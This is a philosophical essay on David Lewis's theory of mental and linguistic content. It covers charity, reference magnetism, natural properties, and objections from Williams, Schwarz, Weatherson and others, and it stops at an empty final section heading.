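The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. Someone in a windowless room may have a bubble that ends at the walls. When Karl throws stones from a mountaintop at night, his bubble must contain the stars if his evidence includes the stars themselves, and the roofs below if his actions include smashing them. But if his evidence consists only of sensations and his actions only of acts of will, the bubble contains little more than his own mind.

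George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that only minds and their ideas exist, could have avoided the problem in this last case. If there is no world beyond people's experiences, an interpreter has no further possibilities to swap. Williams calls this the idealist manoeuvre. Most philosophers would rather keep the external world and conclude either that interpretationism is wrong or, as Lewis thought, that it needs another constraint.

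Bubble interpretations remain a problem even if the interpreter has to work out what Karl experiences. Williams's argument treats Karl's evidence and choices as known, which might seem to give the interpreter too much to start with. Lewis's interpreter has to work out a person's experiences along with everything else, as Elliott replied to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson. But an interpretation that fits when the interpreter knows what Karl experiences will still fit when she has to work it out, and she may then have to consider others as well.

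### What charity can exclude

Fit with behaviour and evidence does not settle what a person believes and desires, so Lewis also relied on principles of charity, which favour reasonable attitudes. Elliott distinguishes three kinds of these principles in Lewis's work. Some limit what people can want for its own sake, others limit which hypotheses they can find plausible before they have any evidence, and the rest exclude very unnatural contents. The first two kinds can exclude a good deal without the third.

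Lewis thought it would be unintelligible for someone to crave a saucer of mud for no further reason, though a potter might want some mud to make a pot. Naturalness doesn't explain this, because, as Schwarz says, a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. Nor does it explain why many strange beliefs are strange. The belief that the Romans invented the bicycle, for example, is about ordinary things.

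Schwarz suspects that these principles would also rule out most of the other perverse interpretations. Wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo is even more unusual than wanting mud. It would be just as unreasonable for someone with an ordinary education to believe that there is nothing beyond the next town. Her evidence doesn't justify the belief, since we have much the same evidence and don't believe it.

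But charity doesn't settle which of two reasonable interpretations is correct. Given her evidence, Mary might reasonably be either 70% or 30% confident that there is life in some distant galaxy. If the galaxy is too far away to affect her, both figures fit her behaviour and evidence equally well. If she says that there is probably life there, charitably assuming that she says what she thinks helps only if her words already have their meanings. On Lewis's account, these meanings come from what she and her neighbours believe. Naturalness doesn't obviously help either, because both interpretations are about the same galaxy and the same property of containing life.

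Charity also needs a standard of what is reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that what counts as charitable depends on the interpreter, since three people with different beliefs and desires would each interpret Karla charitably in a different way. Schwarz has the related worry that a theory of what gives thoughts their content shouldn't mention the content of our own. He suggests replacing the principle that other people share our basic beliefs and desires with a set of specific claims, such as that people don't have a basic desire for a saucer of mud and that they don't believe soup turns into a kangaroo when unobserved.

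This avoids the circularity, but the set would have to be enormous. It would have to cover everything that unobserved soup might turn into, including kangaroos, wombats and teapots, and then do the same for stew, so a general principle would be better.

The simplest candidate is to give people as many true beliefs as possible. That would exclude Mary's belief about the kangaroo, because soup doesn't behave like that. But it would not tell us what she wants, and Lewis rejected it even for beliefs, since people in deceptive conditions ought to have false ones. Imagine a man who lives in a street of real houses and can see what look like more houses on a distant hill. They are painted fronts left over from a film, but he doesn't know this and will never go there. We would say that he mistakenly believes they are real houses, whereas an interpreter who maximised truth would have to say that he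 believes they are fronts.

A better principle would be that people expect things they haven't observed to be like the things they have. This correctly implies that the man expects the buildings on the hill to have rooms, because the ones in his street do. It also seems to exclude the kangaroo and the void. But if any class of things counts as a property, things can be alike in infinitely many ways. Say that a building is a "hollouse" if it is in the man's street and has rooms, or is on the hill and is only a front. Every building he has been inside is a hollouse, so if he believed that the buildings on the hill were fronts, he would be expecting them to be hollouses like the others.

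Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, makes the same point about emeralds. He imagines someone who has seen many green emeralds in a wide range of places. "Grue" is his word for a property that differs from green only in things that she and the people she talks to could never come across. All the emeralds she has seen are both green and grue, and nothing she does will show which she expects the rest to be. Weatherson thinks that charity still favours green, because she would need more evidence to reasonably believe that all emeralds are grue. Schwarz could add this judgement to his set of specific claims, along with one about hollouses, whereas Lewis thought that a single principle about natural properties explained them all.

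## How are natural properties meant to settle content?

Lewis stated his principle about natural properties twice, once for the reference of words and once for the content of thoughts. The version for words is better known, although some commentators deny that he believed it.

### Balancing fit against eligibility

Lewis took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists as an answer to Putnam without being a realist himself. In its simplest form, the idea is that every class is either natural or not, and a predicate can stand only for a natural one. This disqualifies most of the interpretations that make our total theory true, because under them "cat" and "electron" stand for miscellaneous classes. Perhaps none of the interpretations that still qualify makes the theory true, so even an ideal theory could be false, as realists had always thought.

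Lewis found this version too crude because its sharp lines between eligible and ineligible properties are in the wrong places. If only perfectly natural properties were eligible, there could be no word for cats. If every property with a finite definition in perfectly natural terms were eligible, so many peculiar properties would qualify that Putnam's problem might return. Lewis therefore made eligibility a matter of degree and took the correct interpretation to be the one that best balances eligibility and fit. Grue is somewhat eligible, since philosophers often refer to it, but a word stands for grue only if grue fits better than a more natural rival.

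Some invented numbers show how the trade might go. Let F, G and T be perfectly natural properties, and charge one point for each connective in a definition. F costs nothing. The property of being F and T, or G and not T, costs 4 points, because its definition contains "and" twice and "or" and "not" once each. (It has the same form as grue, with F for green, G for blue and T for being observed before *t*.) Suppose that a community applies the word "fim" to many things that are both F and T, and perhaps also to a few things that are G but neither F nor T. Charge an interpretation one more point for each accepted sentence that comes out false on it:

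| Sentences that apply "fim" to things that are G but neither F nor T | Total cost if "fim" stands for F | Total cost if "fim" stands for "F and T, or G and not T" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 |

If there are no such sentences, the two interpretations fit equally well, and "fim" stands for F because F is more natural. Three such sentences are too few to change this, so "fim" still stands for F and the speakers have made three mistakes. With ten, the gain in fit is greater than the 4-point loss in naturalness, so "fim" stands for the grue-like property.

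This weighting of connectives against mistakes is arbitrary. If the penalty for each connective were 3 points, the longer definition's penalty would be 12, and the speakers would have made ten mistakes. Lewis thought that the real weighting is vague and that reference is therefore somewhat indeterminate. He didn't expect this to trouble a sensible realist.

The trade-off also explains how people could have words for cats and stones thousands of years before anyone had a word for quark colour, even if mass, charge and quark colour are the most natural properties. An interpretation on which the ancient word for cats stood for a quark colour would have had perfect eligibility but terrible fit. For Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that does best on balance, even if its referents are only moderately natural.

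Eligibility applies to individual things too. Lewis compared his cat Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce and is made up of whatever is there at the time. The density and chemical composition of the matter change abruptly at Bruce's edges, but not at the edges of the chunk. Bruce is also much more of a centre of causes and effects. So Bruce is a far better candidate for the referent of a name.

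This gives Lewis a reply to the permutation argument. In the three-person language, the shifted interpretation moved each name's referent one place along and compensated by shifting "tall". The names' referents take no longer to define in total, since they are the same three people. But the obvious definition of the shifted "tall" is "is Bob and Ann is tall, or is Cy and Bob is tall, or is Ann and Cy is tall", which contains five connectives as well as three occurrences of "tall". The ordinary interpretation fits equally well and has shorter definitions. Williams agrees that, for this kind of reason, permuted interpretations will at first sight be less eligible.

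Other rival interpretations are harder to rule out. Quine asked what would make a foreign word refer to rabbits rather than to undetached rabbit parts or brief stages of rabbits' lives. Lewis admitted that these seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

### Newton's "mass"

Reference magnetism is the view that a word refers to the more natural of two candidates when its use suits both equally. Williams calls a candidate magnetic if words consistently refer to it rather than to a rival that suits their use equally well, whatever the reason. He points out that someone could accept that some candidates are magnetic without accepting Lewis's explanation of why they are. It is a further claim that the magnetic candidates are the more natural ones.

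Newton's word "mass" is a good test, because relativity theory distinguishes two quantities that he did not. A body's rest mass doesn't depend on how fast it is moving. Its relativistic mass also includes its kinetic energy, and is

*m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *m* is its rest mass, *v* its speed and *c* the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of one kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. Newtonian physicists believed that a body's mass is the same at any speed, which is true of rest mass. They also believed that its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. Field argued in 1973 that their use of the word suited both quantities equally, and concluded that its reference was indeterminate.

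Williams is inclined to say that Newton was talking about rest mass all along. Physicists now generally use "mass" for rest mass, and find it more interesting because it is the same in every frame of reference. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, makes a similar point about simultaneity. Before Einstein, people believed that whether two distant events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the frame of reference. We would say they had a false belief about simultaneity. With enough ingenuity, we could probably find some disjunctive relation of which most of what they said was true, but we don't want to interpret them as being right about something so uninteresting.

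If rest mass is perfectly natural, Lewis's measure gives the result Williams wants, since relativistic mass is defined in terms of rest mass, speed and the speed of light. But Lewis used Newton's "mass" as an example of a word that refers equally to two things. He gave the example before introducing eligibility into his discussion and didn't return to it afterwards. He could say that the difference in naturalness is too small to break the tie, or give up the example.

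The case is weaker evidence for Lewis's theory than it first appears. Williams notes that a causal theorist could reach the same verdict if a body's rest mass has effects and the sum of its mass and kinetic energy does not. It's also hard to separate what Newton meant from how we translate him. Our word "mass" stands for rest mass, so when we say that Newton had views about mass, we attribute to him views about rest mass. If physicists had kept the word for relativistic mass, we might be just as confident that he was talking about relativistic mass.

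Schwarz explains such cases differently. According to a familiar story, people used to call whales fish, and biologists showed that they were wrong because "fish" had always stood for a natural kind that excludes whales. Schwarz doesn't believe the story, but he argues that it wouldn't support magnetism even if it were true. Speakers could have meant by "fish" something like "member of the most natural class that contains these animals". Naturalness would then be part of what they knew about the word's meaning. It would also matter only for some words, since nobody could discover that a man isn't a bachelor by finding that he lacks a hidden feature typical bachelors share.

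Schwarz thinks that if magnetism applied to every word, meanings could be secret. Suppose he introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the Bush administration are a much more natural class without the number 7, so "poiu" might stand for them alone, without Schwarz or anyone else knowing it. Lewis could reply that an explicit definition counts heavily towards fit, and that people who deliberately try to refer to an unnatural class can succeed. This reply probably works for "poiu". But as long as it's vague how fit and naturalness are weighed against each other, it's hard to be sure that nothing similar happens to words without explicit definitions.

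### Eligible thoughts

For thoughts, Lewis made the preference for natural properties part of charity, as a presumption that the contents of people's attitudes are not severely unnatural. Charity therefore favours interpreting people as expecting emeralds to be green rather than grue. It also favours interpreting them as having a basic desire for a long life, rather than a desire for a long life if they were not born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were.

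The presumption is meant to rule out the interpretations that swapping worlds produced, such as the one on which Mary hopes her soup will turn into a kangaroo. It applies mainly to her basic values and how she is disposed to form beliefs, so she can still form strange beliefs if her evidence is strange enough.

Lewis's main illustration is a puzzle that Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Quadding two numbers means adding them if neither is above a certain limit, and answering 5 otherwise. Suppose the limit is a million and Karl has never done a sum with numbers that large. When he sees a plus sign, he intends to add. But every answer he has given is also correct for quaddition. If he has told himself to "add", an interpreter can take that word to mean quadding, and can do the same with anything written in his brain.

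Lewis questioned the reply that Karl is disposed to add larger numbers as well. If Karl's teacher gave him two eighty-digit numbers, he might put his homework away and complain that it was too hard. He would then have neither added nor quadded, although he had intended to add.

Lewis defended what he called the naive solution, on which adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before and quadding them is doing something different. Nothing in Karl amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so he intends to add. This answer requires a theory of properties on which instances of adding really are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not. For Lewis, neither activity is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Addition is therefore the correct interpretation by default, because nothing in Karl positively favours either one.

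Karl could intend to quadd, but as with "fim", a less natural content needs better fit. He might decide tomorrow that it would be fun to tease philosophers by quadding from now on, and explicitly tell himself so. The interpretation on which he intends to add would then fit him too badly to be correct.

This attractive answer depends on a measurement that Lewis never made. Someone who took quadding as basic could define adding as quadding with an exception for large numbers, just as a speaker who started with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" by mentioning *t*. To show that quadding is more complicated than adding, Lewis would need to compare definitions that start from perfectly natural properties, and he gave no definition of adding in those terms.

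A further difficulty is that Lewis's interpretations of thought assign a probability function and a value function to a person as a whole, rather than assigning properties to mental words one at a time. Schwarz remarks in *Lewis on magnetism* that Lewis said very little about how the naturalness of properties is supposed to constrain those functions.

Lewis held that there is no fact about what people think before naturalness comes in, because without the presumption that people mostly think about natural properties, far too many interpretations would be equally good. He therefore rejected the views that the presumption is a psychological discovery, that it is a bold assumption interpreters make without evidence, and that properties are natural because people think about them. All three views assume that what people think is already settled without appeal to naturalness.

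Lewis held that the content of a thought is whatever the highest-scoring interpretation assigns to it, and that naturalness contributes to the score. So contents inevitably tend to be natural, just as football champions tend to have a lot of points because having the most points is what makes a team the champions.

Lewis's argument for this is that we have "no notion how to solve the problem of interpretation" if all properties are equally eligible. The argument would lose much of its force if other principles of charity could exclude the perverse interpretations. Schwarz also doubts that, according to folk psychology, fundamental physics ultimately settles what people believe and want. Lewis's view implies this, because he takes the principles of interpretation to belong to folk psychology and leaves physicists to discover which properties are perfectly natural. Lewis could reply that people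 may tacitly prefer natural contents without knowing that physicists will identify them. Schwarz's doubt still seems fair, because it would be surprising if common sense included such a preference.

### Eligibility as a kind of simplicity

It can seem mysterious that people should be more likely to refer to a property because it is metaphysically fundamental. Williams notes that what the ancient Romans referred to would depend on how those things were related to charge and charm, although no Roman had heard of either. Words like "and" and "every", which belong to the logical vocabulary of the language in which we measure naturalness, also have magnetic meanings, and these have no obvious feature in common with charge. A defender of Lewis might reply that his theory gives the right results and that nothing further needs explaining. Williams calls this reply "flat-footed" and thinks it is difficult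 to decide who is right.

Williams had already offered a better answer in 2007. In his view, the preference for eligible referents follows from claims about laws of nature that Lewis needed anyway.

Suppose that a theory *T* correctly describes the behaviour of every particle, and someone adds a law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so the enlarged theory fits everything that happens just as well as *T*. Lewis didn't believe in special law-making facts that could decide whether the extra law holds. For him, the laws belong to the best theory of what happens, and fit is only one of the things that make a theory good. *T* is better because it is simpler.

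Simplicity has to be objective if it is to help determine the laws, so Lewis compared theories only when they were stated in terms of perfectly natural properties.

Williams applies the same standard to semantics. A semantic theory of English contains an axiom for each word, such as "'atom' applies to a thing if and only if it is an atom". To find out how simple the theory is, we have to replace "is an atom" on the right-hand side with its definition in perfectly natural terms. The length of the axiom is then some constant *k*, for the part that every axiom shares, plus the length *d* of that definition. For a language of *n* words, the complexity of the whole theory is

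(*k* + *d*₁) + (*k* + *d*₂) + … + (*k* + *d*ₙ) = *nk* + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ).

Rival interpretations of the same language have the same *n* and *k*, so they differ only in the sum of the *d*s. But *d* is what Lewis meant by the degree of naturalness of a word's referent, so the simplest theory is also the one with the most eligible referents overall. (This assumes that the theories have the same rules for combining words. If they don't, the complexity of the rules counts too.)

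On this account, eligibility is not a special device for ruling out unwanted interpretations. The account also makes Lewis's earlier and later views on language more continuous. Williams suggests that the later theory keeps Lewis's 1975 idea of a best grammar and adds the objective account of simplicity that he lacked at the time.

If he is right, the later theory can explain, as the earlier one did, why linguists find out what words mean by looking for a simple grammar. If eligibility were a separate requirement, we would have to ask why linguists' usual methods should be any guide to it. Williams credits the philosopher Paul Boghossian with pointing out that this explanation applies only to someone who studies a language from the outside. Ordinary speakers also know what their words mean, and they don't learn it by comparing theories.

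Linguists prefer theories that are simple to state in English with a few technical terms, and no linguist has ever written out an axiom for "cat" in the vocabulary of particle physics. The explanation therefore works only if what is simple in one vocabulary is usually simple in the other. Williams's argument also leaves open why the values of words should be objectively natural rather than, say, easy for linguists to work with, a question Schwarz asks in *Lewis on magnetism*. A defender of Lewis could answer that what is easy for linguists depends on what they think, so appealing to it would be circular if naturalness is also meant to settle the content of thoughts.

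### What did Lewis believe?

Until the mid-2000s, most philosophers who wrote about the subject took Lewis to hold that a word stands for the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Weatherson calls this the orthodox interpretation and includes his own earlier work as an example. Lewis's own papers support this reading. In 1983 he wrote that reference consists partly in the "eligibility of the referent", and in 1984 he wrote that the correct interpretations are those that best balance eligibility against making total theory true.

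Schwarz argues that Lewis was not stating his own view in these passages. The theory Lewis defended there is global descriptivism plus a preference for natural referents. But Lewis introduced the 1984 paper by saying that he would go along with Putnam in discussing language directly, though he thought it would be better to start with people's attitudes. In 1983 he answered Putnam on Putnam's terms, complained that Putnam had described the language of the encyclopedia and left out the language of the pub, and then turned from language to thought.

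Schwarz also thinks that global descriptivism contradicts nearly everything else Lewis wrote about language. It gives no role to conventions, and it works only if something else has already settled the meaning of the logical words. It also requires speakers to have a rich theory. A community with only three sentences, "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining", could use them to tell one another about the weather, and Lewis's account of convention explains how. But their total theory on a given day might consist of the sentence "it's snowing", which gives global descriptivism almost no basis for assigning meanings.

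Schwarz considers the objection that philosophers don't usually defend theories they reject, and replies that Lewis liked to strengthen alternatives to his own views. Lewis once published an attack on one of his own theories under his cat's name. Schwarz allows that naturalness has an indirect effect on language. Perhaps "the sky is blue" means what it does partly because blue is more natural than grue. But the explanation would be that, by the principle of charity, speakers have beliefs and expectations about blue things, and their conventions depend on these.

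Weatherson agrees that the effect is indirect. He thinks that naturalness helps determine which beliefs are reasonable, that charity favours attributing reasonable beliefs, and that speakers' beliefs and expectations determine what their sentences mean. In his view, Lewis changed his theory of rationality in 1983, and any change in his theory of meaning followed from that.

Weatherson then asks what kind of naturalness this is. Metaphysical naturalness accounts for resemblance between things and for the simplicity of laws. Epistemic naturalness makes it reasonable to generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones. Lewis treated them as the same, but some properties seem to have more of one than the other. Colours contribute little to the laws of nature, but we can easily generalise about them. Being an electron is very natural metaphysically, but Weatherson doubts that anyone could reasonably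 generalise from one electron's mass to another's without already knowing that electrons are a natural kind.

Weatherson's best argument concerns beliefs rather than words. For Lewis, to believe that all emeralds are green is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has that property, so sharing it doesn't make things resemble one another in any interesting way. The same is true of living in a world where all emeralds are grue. It's hard to see why either property would be more metaphysically natural than the other. But someone who has seen many green emeralds has good reason to ascribe the green-emerald property to herself and not the grue-emerald property, so the two differ in epistemic naturalness. Weatherson concludes that epistemic naturalness is the kind that matters to content. This conflicts with Williams's view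 that the properties that make laws simple also make semantic theories simple.

Lewis might have replied that the belief that all emeralds are green is more natural because green is a simpler ingredient than grue. On a measure that counts connectives, "all emeralds are green" does have a shorter definition than "all emeralds are grue". That reply would make the two kinds of naturalness coincide in this case, but it doesn't help with electrons.

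Weatherson thinks that the slogan "meaning is use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb but a bad theory. Suppose O'Leary says "the beer is in the fridge" and Daniels walks to the fridge. If the use of the sentence includes only what an observer could see and hear, then use and naturalness together may not be enough to determine what it means. If use also includes what O'Leary and Daniels believe and want, then naturalness has already helped determine those attitudes, and adding it again would count it twice. The slogan works better for a linguist who is studying the word "green" and takes the rest of the language for granted. She can look at which things people call green and what their hearers then expect, and choose the most natural property that fits both.

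Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride have defended the common reading with evidence from Lewis's letters, several of which Schwarz discusses in *Lewis on magnetism*. In 1988 Lewis wrote that once the excessively "gruesome" interpretations were ruled out, he hoped fit could decide among the rest. In 2001 he wrote that fairly determinate content of thought or language requires reference magnetism. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride also deny that the common reading conflicts with his account of convention. They argue that conventions give whole sentences their truth conditions but leave the reference of words open, so global descriptivism and naturalness could settle that reference.

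Schwarz replies that the letters are compatible with his interpretation. Lewis thought that naturalness was a good answer to Putnam given Putnam's assumptions, and in the 1988 letter he repeated that Putnam ignored the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language. Schwarz also argues that we can't simply say that conventions settle part of the content and global descriptivism settles the rest.

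He imagines a community that speaks a small part of English and whose only mistake is to accept "all birds breathe fire". In the example, birds are the only animals that use air sacs to breathe. If "breathe fire" stood for using air sacs, the community's total theory would be true, and the referent would be fairly natural. According to global descriptivism, this interpretation might therefore be correct. But by convention, the sentence is true only if all birds breathe fire. Given that truth condition and the ordinary rules for combining words, "breathe fire" can't stand for using air sacs.

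The example seems to succeed against global descriptivism as Lewis described it in 1984. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride can avoid it because they require referents to be compatible with the truth conditions that conventions have established. Schwarz accepts that this position is coherent, but points out that conventions would then settle the truth conditions, and naturalness would only choose between grammars that generate them. That isn't the theory in Lewis's 1984 paper, where naturalness is meant to let some sentences of our total theory be false.

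The best evidence against Schwarz's interpretation is a footnote that he found himself. In a 1993 paper about the many overlapping lumps of matter that are each candidates for being a certain cat, Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others "to be referents or objects of thought", and that the more eligible candidate is selected by default. He cited his reply to Putnam. Schwarz had earlier described this footnote as concerning only thought, which he now admits was a mistake. He still gives his interpretation a probability of 80 to 90%, and is about 99% sure that Lewis didn't accept the whole theory Lewis defended in 1984.

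Schwarz is probably right about the whole theory, because it fits badly with Lewis's work on convention. The footnote and the letter from 2001 make it harder to believe that Lewis rejected reference magnetism as well. But it isn't clear from them whether he thought naturalness affects the reference of words directly, or only through the thoughts of the people who use them.

### What depends on the answer

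If Lewis accepted global descriptivism with naturalness added, his theory of language has serious problems whatever one thinks of natural properties. Schwarz considers that view hopeless. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, who attribute it to Lewis, say in their exchange with Schwarz that they also believe it is false, though for different reasons.

The version in which naturalness only chooses between grammars is more plausible. Conventions would fix the truth conditions of ordinary sentences, so nobody could say something false merely because a similar property was more natural. But this version is true only if the ordinary referents of words are more natural overall than their rivals. If some bizarre assignment of referents generated the same truth conditions and was more natural, this version would give "London" the wrong referent.

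On Schwarz's reading, Lewis's theory of language doesn't face that risk, because the values that a grammar assigns to words are only tools for working out the truth conditions of sentences. He thinks we could remove naturalness from Lewis's account of content without much damage. The permutation argument would then show only that many assignments of values to words are equally good. Schwarz says Lewis had a separate explanation of why people who say "dogs bark" are talking about dogs. This reading will disappoint philosophers who want the grammar itself to determine what "London" refers to.

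Weatherson's reading would make Lewis's theory less dependent on controversial metaphysics. Every emerald anyone has seen is green, but each also has the property of being green if observed and purple otherwise. If the evidence supported generalisations about both properties equally, we could never learn what colour unobserved emeralds are. So anyone who thinks induction is reasonable needs some distinction like epistemic naturalness, even if she doesn't believe in an elite group of properties that physicists will discover.

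Weatherson allows that epistemic naturalness might be very different from metaphysical naturalness, and might even depend on which generalisations people actually make. Lewis could not have accepted that dependence, because he wanted naturalness to help explain what people believe, and which generalisations they make is itself a fact about what they believe.

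## Can naturalness be measured so that ordinary words get the right referents?

Lewis measured a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in terms of fundamental physics, and for most of the things people talk about, nobody knows how long that definition would be. Drobňák (2017), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, borrows a simplified definition of a hydrogen atom from the American philosopher Theodore Sider, a leading defender of reference magnetism:

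∃*x*∃*y*(*Ex* ∧ *Py* ∧ *Rxy*)

In words, there is an electron that orbits a proton. A full definition would be longer, since protons consist of quarks. A definition of being human would have to describe everything human in terms of properties such as mass, charge and spin, and Drobňák thinks that fairness and selfishness would be harder still to define. Williams admits to having no clue what a microphysical definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like.

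Long definitions are not a problem for Lewis, because he only needs to compare their lengths. If the shortest definitions of green and blue have a million connectives each, the obvious definition of grue has over two million. Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, makes the same point about permuted interpretations, which need extra symbols for the permutation however long the ordinary definitions are. The argument assumes that the shortest definition of a permuted interpretation starts by defining the ordinary one, which is plausible but unproved.

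The comparison also requires the definitions to be finite. Shoes can be leather, wood or plastic, and there could have been shoes made of materials unknown to our physics. If infinitely many arrangements of particles would count as a shoe, the only microphysical definition of "shoe" may be an infinite list. A grue-like rival to "shoe" would also have an infinite definition, and it's unclear in what sense one would be longer than the other. In 2007, Williams argued that Lewis's measure could give the wrong results even if every ordinary property has a finite definition.

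### Talking about numbers without knowing it

Williams constructs his rival interpretation using the logician Leon Henkin's method for building a model of any consistent theory out of the theory's own names, rather than by permuting the ordinary interpretation. Suppose our total theory is that Rex is a dog, Rex barks, Rex is Fido, Tom isn't a dog and Tom doesn't bark. We put "Rex" and "Fido" into one group, because the theory includes "Rex is Fido", and "Tom" into another. We let each name refer to its own group, and let "dog" and "barks" apply only to the group that contains "Rex" and "Fido". Every sentence of the theory is true on this interpretation, although "dog" now applies to a collection of words.

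As Drobňák explains, Williams replaces the names with numbers. If we use 1 for "Rex" and "Fido" and 2 for "Tom", then "Rex is a dog" is a truth about the number 1. Real people's total theory is much bigger, and Henkin's method first extends it. It adds a name wherever the theory implies that something exists without naming it, and it settles every question the theory leaves open. "Dog" then applies to a number *n* if the extended theory contains the sentence that calls the *n*th thing a dog.

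Logicians can code sentences as numbers, so if people accept only finitely many platitudes, we can write this condition in the language of arithmetic. The same definition works for "barks" and "shoe" if we change the code for the word. On this interpretation, someone who says that a dog is barking is making a complicated mathematical claim.

The length of these definitions depends on which sentences people accept, not on what dogs are made of. Williams therefore imagines a world that duplicates ours from the quarks up, but where quarks consist of smaller particles with more fundamental properties. The inhabitants live as we do and accept the same platitudes. The definition of their ordinary interpretation is longer than ours because it has to go down one more layer, but the definition of the arithmetical interpretation doesn't get any longer.

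Some invented numbers show where this leads. Suppose that the ordinary referent of a word takes 1,000 connectives to define on average, that every extra layer of particles doubles this, and that the arithmetical referent takes 5,000. With *n* extra layers, the ordinary referent takes 1,000 × 2ⁿ:

| Extra layers | Ordinary referent | Arithmetical referent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
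| 2 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 5,000 |

In the world with three extra layers, the arithmetical interpretation makes total theory true and has the more natural referents. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean.

The permutation argument threatened to show that the reference of "dog" is indeterminate. In a Pythagorean world, Lewis's measure would give "dog" a determinate referent, but the wrong one. Nobody knows how many layers our world has or how long the definitions are, so for all we know our world is Pythagorean. Williams concludes that interpretationists should give up Lewis's criterion in its present form.

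### Replies to the arithmetical interpretation

The *Philosophical Review* published Williams's paper with comments by Timothy Bays and John Hawthorne. Bays wrote that the challenge affects the core of Lewis's account of interpretation as well as his answer to Putnam. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, counts Hawthorne's comment and Williams's paper among the serious objections to reference magnetism. Weatherson points out that neither Bays nor Hawthorne disputes Williams's reading of Lewis, and thinks they should have.

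On Weatherson's reading, Lewis can reject the arithmetical interpretation because it makes people's actions unintelligible. Suppose O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, and Daniels hears him and walks to the fridge. The obvious explanation is that Daniels wants beer and has just learned where it is. If O'Leary's words expressed a mathematical truth, they would give Daniels no reason to go to the fridge rather than to the bathroom. Weatherson grants that O'Leary would trivially believe this truth, even though he seems to have no reason to, because on Lewis's coarse-grained view of content every mathematical truth is the same proposition, the set of all possible worlds.

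The philosopher Michael Morreau suggested that Daniels's walk might be a remark in some complicated sign language, and a sensible reply to O'Leary's mathematics. Weatherson answers with an example of an action that takes more effort. When the mayor of New York announced the evacuation of Lower Manhattan before a hurricane, Weatherson's family packed up and left with an infant. It would be irrational to go to so much trouble to make a mathematical remark to the mayor, especially since the mayor couldn't see it.

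I find this reply convincing if conventions settle the truth conditions of whole sentences, as Lewis thought. "The beer is in the fridge" has to be false in worlds where the beer is in the car, but mathematical facts are the same in every world. An interpreter could let "beer" and "fridge" apply to different numbers in different worlds, depending on where the beer is. But the definitions of those words would have to mention beer, or something physical that varies with it, so they would also get longer with each new layer of particles. Williams's argument is therefore much more damaging to global descriptivism than to the view that naturalness is used only to choose between grammars.

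Drobňák defends Lewis's measure more directly. Extra layers of particles may affect how natural the arithmetical interpretation is, even though they don't affect how well it fits. Naturalness depends on definitions in fundamental terms. If nothing connects numbers to fundamental properties, the arithmetical interpretation has no degree of naturalness, and Drobňák thinks it should be excluded from the comparison.

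Perhaps some mathematical properties are fundamental too. Suppose that the arithmetical interpretation takes 2,000 connectives to define in mathematical terms and the ordinary one takes 2,500 in physical terms. Drobňák argues that concluding from this that the arithmetical one is more natural would be like measuring one high jumper in centimetres and another in inches, then comparing the numbers without converting them. Nobody has a conversion rate between mathematical and physical connectives, and Drobňák doubts that anyone could find one that isn't arbitrary.

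Drobňák therefore requires rival interpretations to be defined in the same fundamental terms. If those terms are physical, a number has to be defined indirectly, by its role in a larger theory that also contains physical terms. Every referent in the arithmetical interpretation would need such a definition, but only some of the ordinary referents would, so the ordinary interpretation is probably shorter.

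The analogy with high jumping is less convincing than it looks. On Williams's reconstruction, all definitions are written in a single language, which has a predicate for every perfectly natural property. Lewis never suggested that we need a conversion rate between mass and charge, though they are very different. If some mathematical relations are perfectly natural, they belong in the same language, and we can count connectives as usual. We also cannot exclude numbers, because "seven" refers to one. Whatever definition makes seven eligible for "seven" is also available to the arithmetical interpretation. Drobňák may still be right about which interpretation is shorter, but that depends on definitions that no one has written.

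### More natural properties

Williams considers whether interpretationists could respond to a failure of Lewis's measure by counting more properties as perfectly natural, which would shorten the definitions. Williams calls this view macronaturalism. Lewis valued natural properties for their role in resemblance, laws and causation. But we also find resemblance, laws and causation in geology, biology and ecology, so perhaps some biological properties are as natural as charge. The definition of "cat" might then be fairly short.

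This makes it harder to explain reference in non-semantic terms. Psychology and semantics are also sciences, and someone who accepts perfectly natural biological properties may have no principled reason to reject perfectly natural beliefs, desires or a perfectly natural reference relation. An account of reference that starts from such properties assumes what it was meant to explain. Macronaturalists could stop at biology, but they would still need long definitions for "shoe" and for ethical words such as "cruel". Starting from fewer properties would let them explain more, but they would also have to define more.

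Macronaturalism also has awkward consequences outside the philosophy of language. Many followers of Lewis think that perfectly natural properties can vary independently of one another. David Chalmers's dualism about consciousness allows this, because it holds that an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack consciousness. But it's hard to believe that an exact physical duplicate of a cat could fail to be alive. If every such duplicate must be alive, then being alive is necessarily connected to physical properties it was supposed to be independent of. Biological kinds also have vague boundaries, so macronaturalism might make the world's basic structure vague. Williams is reluctant to revise our whole view of that structure for the sake of a theory about language.

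### Ranking whole interpretations

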